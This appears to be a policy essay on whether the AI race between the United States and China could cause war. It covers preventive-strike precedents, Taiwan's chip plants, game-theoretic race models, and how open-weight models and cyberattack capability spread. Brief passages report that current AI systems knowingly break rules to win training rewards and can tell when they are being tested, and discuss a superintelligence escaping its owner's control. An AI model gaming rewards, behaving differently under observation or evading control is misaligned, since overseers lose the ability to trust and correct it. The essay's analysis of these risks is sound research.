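The closest precedents are attempts to stop rivals from acquiring nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, some American officers and public figures wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built a large arsenal. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of 1950, rejected the idea, estimating that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. In 1954, the Eisenhower administration also ruled out preventive war. American leaders expected an enormous shift in power but held back, largely because they doubted that an attack would succeed and feared terrible retaliation against their allies.

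The United States considered a much smaller operation against China. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. A State Department analysis had argued that a strike would probably only delay the programme, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power. In the model's terms, the expected delay was short and Δ was small.

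On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate at the time, but Saddam Hussein's government responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one, since the reactor was under international inspection and poorly suited to producing weapons material.

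Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz without an open attack. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 of them. Iran replaced the machines and continued enrichment. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. Iran did not respond with military force, although American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on US banks.

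Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases give little guidance on how China or the United States would respond to an attack. A year's delay made little difference to a bomb programme that could start again, but in an intelligence explosion it might be long enough for the attacker to take the lead. However, destroying a data centre does not destroy a trained model if its owner has a copy elsewhere.

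### What might trigger an attack on an AI programme

Rendall and colleagues think that an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Intelligence services could look for signs of one in the places Katzke and Futerman list: energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' activity. A government might be alarmed if a rival was building enormous data centres, its best researchers had stopped publishing, and a leaked report showed that AI was doing most of their work, although none of this would prove that a decisive advantage was near.

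Evidence that AI was about to undermine a state's nuclear deterrent would be even more alarming. In the essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt notes that a state could have an incentive to attack before the new weapon worked, because its owner might use it as soon as it was ready. Mueller adds that the leader in AI might also attack to stop others from catching up.

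There are good reasons to doubt that either government would attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use, in which case an attack would hurt China's own plans. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

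Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI concluded from a RAND study of preventive attack that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to use force. Keeping them ignorant would hardly be safer, since they might then learn of AI's potential during a crisis.

Katzke and Futerman describe a similar dilemma about security. China has less reason to attack American laboratories if it can keep up by stealing their work. Better security would prevent that theft and make an attack look more attractive. Moving the work into a few heavily guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in one strike.

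They conclude that the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they had a good chance of winning. They consider secrecy unrealistic at the scale required, and a close race would leave no time for safety. However, they assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, which is far from certain given the obstacles to disarming a nuclear power. Their argument is most useful as a reply to people who expect a decisive advantage and see it as a reason to race.

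### Why Taiwan is a flash point

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the dispute could lead to war even without AI. But the island also has the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips for companies such as Nvidia. A conflict over Taiwan would therefore affect which country could train and run the most powerful AI.

Fearon's theory suggests that compromise is harder over territory that makes its owner stronger, because giving it up weakens a state in every later negotiation. In 1939 Finland refused to hand over a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. The Soviet Union then invaded. The problem is worst when even the smallest possible concession greatly shifts the balance of power. Taiwan's chip plants come close to this because so much of the world's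 production is in one place.

China could not count on gaining Taiwan's chip production by force. The plants might not survive an invasion, and they need machines from abroad, above all from the Dutch company ASML. But a blockade or war could cut American AI companies off from their main supply of chips without China attacking the United States. China would also suffer, but less if export controls already kept it from buying the best chips, or if its own factories had improved. A Chinese government that feared American superintelligence would then have another reason to act against Taiwan, which would also give the United States more reason to defend it.

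A state might also attack a rival's AI programme during a war that began for other reasons. Mueller notes that in a conflict over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. Each government might then struggle to tell whether the other was fighting for Taiwan or trying to win the AI race.

### How leaders might miss a peaceful bargain

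Cotton-Barratt separates two dangers. The first is fundamental instability, where no peaceful arrangement exists that every side has an interest in keeping, as in the commitment problem. The second is a failure to navigate, where such an arrangement exists but leaders do not reach it in time. Fearon's model leaves out much of the second danger because the states in it are rational and understand their situation.

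Negotiations to avoid war could fail in several ways. Leaders might misjudge their position and hold out for terms they wrongly consider fair. The only workable deal might be too complicated and unfamiliar for anyone to trust in time. Some governments might refuse to give up any sovereignty, even to prevent a war. A dictator who expected AI to make popular support unnecessary might choose a war that was bad for the country.

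Cotton-Barratt thinks it is probably easier to prevent these failures than to remove fundamental instability, and recommends working out early how countries could share the power from AI as well as the wealth. Many leaders want influence for its own sake, so a promise of money might not satisfy them. Fearon's theory supports sharing power, because a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength if this may prevent an attack. European powers once did something similar when they let rivals take compensating territory. With AI, a state could share computing power or access to its best models, though this would also spread dangerous capabilities.

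Promises about how a state will use superintelligence are harder to enforce. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that treaties normally hold because other countries can punish a cheat, but a state with a decisive advantage would not have to fear punishment. The essay mentions two possible remedies: much better lie detection, which could show whether leaders meant what they signed, and an AI built to refuse to help its own country subjugate others. Neither is available in a form that a rival would trust.

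*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. The paper concludes that this would be very difficult if rivals were confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. It finds better prospects in the more likely case that rivals fear this outcome but are unsure of it, because a partly convincing promise might be enough to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack.

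### Would faster progress be safer?

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether the world should hurry through the period before AGI. Kreps favours speed combined with openness, but does not expect governments to publish their models' code. Kreps also hopes that AGI would later help leaders foresee how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions. Kreps admits that a state that opens up alone could put itself at a disadvantage, and so suggests small steps that each side can check.

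Brundage replies that the pace of change makes a crisis hard to manage. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, build contacts between their armed forces, and agree on ways to avoid misunderstandings. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. A government might conclude that it had almost no time left to act, and so strike on incomplete information.

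Fearon's distinction between secrets and commitments helps settle part of the dispute. Kreps has a good case for openness, because it can prevent a war caused by a false belief about who is ahead. But openness cannot solve the commitment problem, which exists even when both sides have the same accurate information. If test results showed that a rival really was about to gain an overwhelming lead, publishing them could make an attack more likely. The LessWrong essay makes the same point. Brundage has the better argument about speed, because faster progress increases the shift in power per year, which is what leads to war in the model.

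Mazarr questions whether power will shift quickly enough to prompt an attack. If AI advances in the small, uneven steps he expects, neither side could identify the right moment to strike. He considers some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. He also argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that information about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war.

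This is the peaceful case in the model, where power shifts by a few points a year and the two sides can adjust their bargain as they go. It fits the current attitudes Mazarr reports. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a long competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best AI system.

Gradual progress inside a laboratory may look sudden from outside. If a company keeps its strongest models to itself for a year and a rival government then discovers them, the government learns of a year's progress in one day. It may react as if the balance of power had shifted overnight.

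## Why do rivals race, and what would make restraint rational?

A government that decides against attacking a rival's AI programme can still try to outrun it. The main danger then is loss of control, because safety work takes time and the side that skips it may finish first. Game theorists have modelled the choice between racing and holding back in several ways, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player would do better by changing only its own strategy. They disagree about whether a more dangerous technology makes countries more careful. Much of the disagreement is about whether a country that holds back makes a disaster less likely.

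### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

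A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

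s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

Knowing more about a rival's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when both teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if e is 1, and from zero to 42% if e is 0.5. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is a drawback of the openness that Sarah Kreps recommends in her volume with colleagues. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

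### A prisoner's dilemma between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to governments. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. Four numbers determine what they get:

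- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first against one that accelerates. It is less than 0.5.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

The game is symmetric, so one country's expected payoffs are enough to describe it:

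| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline pace** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of coming first, but loses c. If one country accelerates, both bear c whether or not the other does too, so the other always does better by accelerating.

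Suppose, with invented figures, that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, and what happens depends on whether c is smaller or larger than that:

| A country's payoff if... | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| both keep to the baseline pace | 6 | 6 |
| it accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| it holds back alone | 3 | 1 |
| both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With c = 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, but when both accelerate, each gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back. With c = 3, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by being the only one to accelerate. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 3. This is a coordination game, and a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that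 its rival will too.

### When repetition helps

Governments revise their AI policy over time, so Abraham and colleagues also have the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Both gain something from ordinary AI in the meantime, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once.

Whether the threat works depends on how likely AGI is to arrive before the other country can respond. If ordinary AI earns the same at either pace, the condition for restraint in their model simplifies to

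c > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B).

With c = 1 and a gain of 2, the countries can therefore cooperate if the chance of AGI in each round is below 50%, although the same payoffs produced a prisoner's dilemma in the single game. A country that cheats gets only one round's head start and then faces a more dangerous race. Cooperation is easier if steady development earns more than a mutual race, and harder if accelerating alone brings large immediate profits. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, cooperation fails from the start, because both players would cheat in the last round and so have no reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the first.

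A round in this model is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. If a laboratory can conceal its progress for a year, and AGI is likely to arrive within that time, the punishment comes too late. The short AGI timelines forecast in 2026, and the models that laboratories have not released, therefore make cooperation harder.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are identical and agree on the risks. They acknowledge that a country might do better by copying the winner. An accident caused by haste could also set off a public backlash that slows the country that hurried.

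### Sabotage, wonder weapons and preemption

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds sabotage to the rivals' choices. In the model, the American and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but if the game is played only once, each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse.

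Root's result on repetition need not contradict Abraham and colleagues, because repeated play makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Two countries that sabotage each other in every round can also be in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to stop.

Root's last version includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI with goals its makers did not intend. These dangers could give the two governments a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation, much as a large enough c does in Abraham and colleagues' game.

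### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the idea that a big enough shared danger will restrain anyone. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and each country must decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. The leader's payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

Here V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the benefits, I is the leader's investment, and D is the loss each country would suffer in a disaster. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country deploys as soon as V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], whatever the size of D.

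For example, let π = 0.8, I = 1 and S = 0. Each country will deploy once V is above 1.25, however bad the disaster would be. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V is above 3.75 when D is 10, or above 26.25 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse because only the threshold for positive expected value rises.

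A nuclear first strike is different because waiting offers protection. If each side can retaliate, a country that waits can expect peace to continue, and Tan sets the value of waiting at zero. The full expected loss from a failed strike then counts against attacking. If π is now the chance that the strike succeeds, the same figures give a threshold of 3.75 when D is 10 and 26.25 when D is 100. More destructive weapons make a nuclear power more cautious, but in Tan's AGI race a country that waits suffers the same disaster if its rival makes the mistake.

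A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D at 10, its threshold falls from 1.25 to zero, so it would deploy an AGI of no economic value to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Each country can believe that the other's AGI is the more dangerous one. Tan finds the same reasoning among the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified their company's part in the race by pointing to less trustworthy rivals.

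Tan therefore expects little from "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable accidents. Such an accident might convince everyone that D is larger than they thought, but it would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

One way to make the leader more cautious is to require a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys an AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to each country to make the leader as cautious as is best for both countries together. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but smaller deposits would still help. Another way is to share the benefits. With D at 10 and the other figures unchanged, promising the follower 40% of the benefits would raise the threshold for deployment from 1.25 to 6.25, the best level for both countries together. However, this promise would run into the commitment problem.

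Tan's result also depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys immediately and with the same risk. If both waited, their safety research would have time to improve. Tan accepts that a leader could reasonably slow down if it had reliable evidence that its rival was far from AGI. But near the end of the race, reliable evidence about a rival's progress might panic the country that was behind into deploying an unsafe system.

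### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a sufficiently large danger can make a state pause even while its rival races. In the paper's model, two states compete to build superintelligence. A state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses avoids this risk but moves more slowly.

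A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs both states C. If the other state wins safely, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The states' chances of winning depend on the gap in their capabilities and on how uncertain the technology is. Four "strategic worlds" are possible:

- In Preemption, both states race because they fear defeat more than catastrophe.
- In Trust, both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
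- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

Their formulas show how great the danger must be before states pause. Suppose that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). Both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the world of Trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.

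The second threshold is the point at which pausing becomes worthwhile for a state whose equal is racing. That state has a 50% chance of winning if it races too, but only 18% if it pauses. Pausing therefore cuts its chance of a safe victory from 42.5% to 18%. It also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%, because the state that pauses might still win. That small reduction in risk is worth the lost chance of winning once a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. If W is only 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

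A gap in capability can leave only one side willing to pause. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 boost a state gets from cutting corners, and C is 3. The leading state then pauses, but the other state races and has a 38% chance of winning. The remaining risk of catastrophe is nearly 6%.

### Why the models disagree

The models of Abraham, Tan and Roussel differ in what a country achieves by holding back:

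| Model | Does restraint reduce the danger if the rival races? | Can a greater danger lead to restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | No, one hasty country is enough to create the full risk | Yes, if each country expects the other to hold back |
| Tan | No, the rival deploys with the same risk | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, the careful country may still win | Yes, and a great enough danger is sufficient whatever the rival does |

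Tan agrees with Abraham and colleagues about how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. They reach different conclusions because Abraham and colleagues consider the choice before the race begins, when both countries can still hold back, while Tan's analysis starts when they no longer can.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result partly because, in their model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and will do so with perfect safety. Such a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to the ban many people mean by a moratorium. If pausing meant stopping work altogether, a racing rival would be certain to win and the risk would return to 15%. The best reply would then be to race, however large C was, as Tan concludes.

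Roussel and colleagues also think that governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite surveys, open letters, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and several countries' safety institutes. But most of the government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration took office. According to Rendall and colleagues, that administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended.

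### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, racing for it becomes more dangerous, partly because a rival might attack.

The risk of losing control of AI is another reason for restraint. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one country such a large lead, and researchers would then have little time to check that their methods of control still worked. A race makes this worse by drawing people and money away from safety.

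Even a project that avoided war and kept control of its AI could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Since a racing project has to be fast and secret, the public and its representatives would have little say in how it distributed that power.

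Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, the same kind of game as Abraham and colleagues' with c = 3. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold in the earlier example was two-thirds, so how much trust is required depends heavily on how bad a government thinks a race would be.

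A government that cares only about survival might still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% risk of losing control if they go ahead now, and a 20% risk that China will build superintelligence if they hold back, which they consider just as bad. They will go ahead because that risk is lower. But even an imperfect agreement, with some means of checking compliance, would lead them to hold back if it cut the risk of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

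The argument is weaker against people who want only a general lead in technology, a position Katzke and Futerman describe as dominant in American politics. Gradual progress would also weaken their argument, but it would weaken the case for a desperate race too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner defends racing on different grounds, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would neither attack nor catch up and that the American government would use the time for safety. They add that a race discourages the two countries from working together on safety research and makes public debate about the risks harder.

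Researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of the AI researchers surveyed thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Existing systems sometimes knowingly break rules to obtain the rewards used in their training, and the most advanced can often tell when they are being tested. These findings suggest that developers need more time than a race would allow, although they do not show that superintelligence would escape control.

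### Is there a race?

American politicians and companies often talk as if the race had already begun. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

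Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. They find little evidence of it in China's public statements or behaviour, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation. The US government has not always acted as though it were racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

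The evidence about China is limited to what it does in public, and a secret government programme would leave few public traces, at least early on. Some of the public evidence does suggest Chinese interest in superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is not a national strategy, but foreign governments may find it hard to tell the two apart.

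The companies are competing with one another, whatever their governments intend. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded a team it had set up to work on controlling superintelligence, which Tan takes as a sign that companies are trading safety for speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors makes a disaster more likely in most circumstances. The companies would still be competing even if China dropped out.

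If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, the two governments can still make the choice that Abraham and colleagues describe, before either is committed to a race. American talk of winning makes restraint less likely because it gives Chinese leaders reason to expect that the United States will accelerate no matter what China does. Rendall and colleagues suggest sending the opposite signal by sharing solutions to safety problems. This would help even without an agreement, because no country gains if its rival loses control of its AI. They point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

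## How does the spread of advanced AI change the risk of war?

Sharing safety methods gives a rival little extra power, but most other AI technology has military uses. The spread of that technology can reduce the risk of war by keeping the United States and China close enough in capability that neither fears being left behind, but it also gives others the means to start a crisis between them.

### How advanced AI spreads

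Advanced AI reaches new users in five main ways:

- Open-weight release. A company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The company cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards.
- Theft. The weights are computer files, so a spy who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.
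- Copying from outputs, or distillation. A developer puts a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only a customer account, though the copy usually picks up only part of the original's ability.
- Chip smuggling. Middlemen buy restricted chips and pass them on to buyers who could not get an export licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is more power than a typical large nuclear reactor produces.
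- Falling cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two.

Terrorists gain most from models they can download for free and from falling costs, because they could not train a powerful model themselves. Stolen weights and smuggled chips are more useful to a government that already has an AI industry.

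Falling costs also weaken any policy that relies on restricting who can get large computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems from at most a year earlier.

### How large are the gaps?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is often used as a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the first gap by finding when a publicly sold closed model first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

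The lag between open models and the best closed models grows by a day for every day without a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Averages are therefore more reliable than the figure for any one day. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag at four months for the first months of 2026.

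The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for war than most other skills. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated it at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

China's progress in AI cyberattack ability has been uneven. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a joint British and American assessment in July gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. By December, AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro could hack simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted-access model from June.

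*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on a small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected organisation.

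None of these figures measures the whole gap between the two countries. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the accounts of unreleased American models suggest that the true lead is longer. The United States also has far more computing power for running its models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, while China has received about 10%. Even if two countries had equally good models, one that could run seven times as many copies would have an advantage.

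### Why a narrow gap makes a preventive attack less likely

A state has less reason to attack a leader that it can keep up with. In the earlier example, which uses Fearon's model of preventive war, the weaker state would accept up to a 2.7% risk of nuclear escalation to delay a 30-point shift in power by a year. If it expected to stay close behind the leader and so lose only six points, it would accept a risk of up to 0.5% for the same delay.

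Open-weight models, theft and smuggling help keep the gap between American and Chinese AI small. A Chinese government that can download a model three months behind the best American one has less to fear than one whose models are years behind.

However, the gap in ability can grow even when the gap in months does not. At the faster pace that METR measured inside Anthropic, a three-month lead equaled about seven points on a score that combines many tests, up from about four at the old pace. In an intelligence explosion, a three-month lead might make the follower's models obsolete.

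A close race also makes AI development less safe, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues showed. Policies that narrow the gap may therefore reduce the risk of an attack but increase the risk of losing control of AI.

### More people who could start a crisis

Only the spread of AI to the rival great power brings the benefit of a narrow gap. Its spread to others increases the number of possible attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that each group able to carry out a very destructive attack has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then about 10% a year with ten such groups and about 63% with a hundred.

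Cyberattacks that once required a skilled team are becoming cheap. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could build attacks on Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

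The same models can help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one to help protect itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. But a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Defenders with the money and staff to act quickly probably have the advantage, which leaves many hospitals, water companies and local governments exposed.

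In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that the main threat from AGI is the "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction, more than war between great powers. He expects that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons and run propaganda campaigns large enough to damage a society's cohesion.

Fearon has a strong reason for this ranking. Nuclear deterrence works because a government has cities to lose and an enemy knows where they are. A small group may have no territory to threaten and may not care whether it survives. Decoys and hidden submarines, which protect a country's nuclear forces from a clever rival, do not protect against an engineered virus.

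The ranking is less convincing if it treats terrorism and great-power war as separate dangers. An attack by a small group can lead to a war between states, especially if the victim misidentifies the attacker.

### How a third party could start a war between great powers

The following imaginary crisis shows how this might happen:

1. The United States and China are in a military confrontation over Taiwan. Each expects the other to begin any war with cyberattacks.
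2. A criminal gang with no ties to either government uses a downloaded Chinese model to break into an American satellite company and demand a ransom. The gang does not realise that US forces in the Pacific depend on the company. Its attack cuts off some of their communications.
3. American investigators find that the intruders' methods resemble those of a Chinese military unit.
4. China denies responsibility. It would also deny a real attack, so the denial tells American officials little. To prove its innocence, China would have to open the records of its own hackers, which would expose their real operations.
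5. Investigators need weeks to reach a firm conclusion. The president's advisers fear that a Chinese attack could come within days, so the president orders a limited cyberattack on a Chinese military network.
6. Chinese leaders know that they did not attack the satellite company. They take the American action for the start of a war and retaliate.

Everyone in this story acts rationally, and only the gang does anything its government would not defend. The investigators' crucial error is in interpreting the evidence. Suppose they begin with even odds that China was responsible. If the methods they found would appear in 90% of Chinese attacks but only 5% of attacks by others, the chance that China did it rises to 95%. Now suppose AI allows many groups to use the same methods, so that they appear in 45% of attacks by others. The same evidence then supports a probability of only 67%, but investigators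 who have not noticed the change will still tell the president it is 95%.

A terrorist group or a smaller state could gain from a war between its enemies, so it might also pose as a great power when it attacks. A Chinese open-weight model would be an obvious tool because it is free and its use would suggest that China was responsible. An engineered disease would be even harder to trace, because doctors might not know at first whether the outbreak was natural.

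Something like the first steps of this scenario happened in February 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Intruders broke into a series of American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Nobody retaliated, so investigators had time to trace the attacks. Within weeks, they found that the intruders were two teenagers in California, helped by a young hacker in Israel.

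Governments usually have that time. They rarely answer a cyberattack with military force, and Iran did not do so after Stuxnet. AI may also help investigators find the real culprit faster. The danger is greatest when forces are already on alert and the attack damages something a country would need in the first hours of a war, such as its early-warning satellites.

A country that correctly identifies its attackers can still go to war with a state it holds responsible for them. In 1914 a group of young Bosnian Serbs killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne with weapons supplied by Serbian officers. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and within weeks most of Europe's great powers were fighting. If a group used a Chinese open-weight model to attack the United States, Americans might likewise blame China for releasing the model.

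### Controlling chips like uranium

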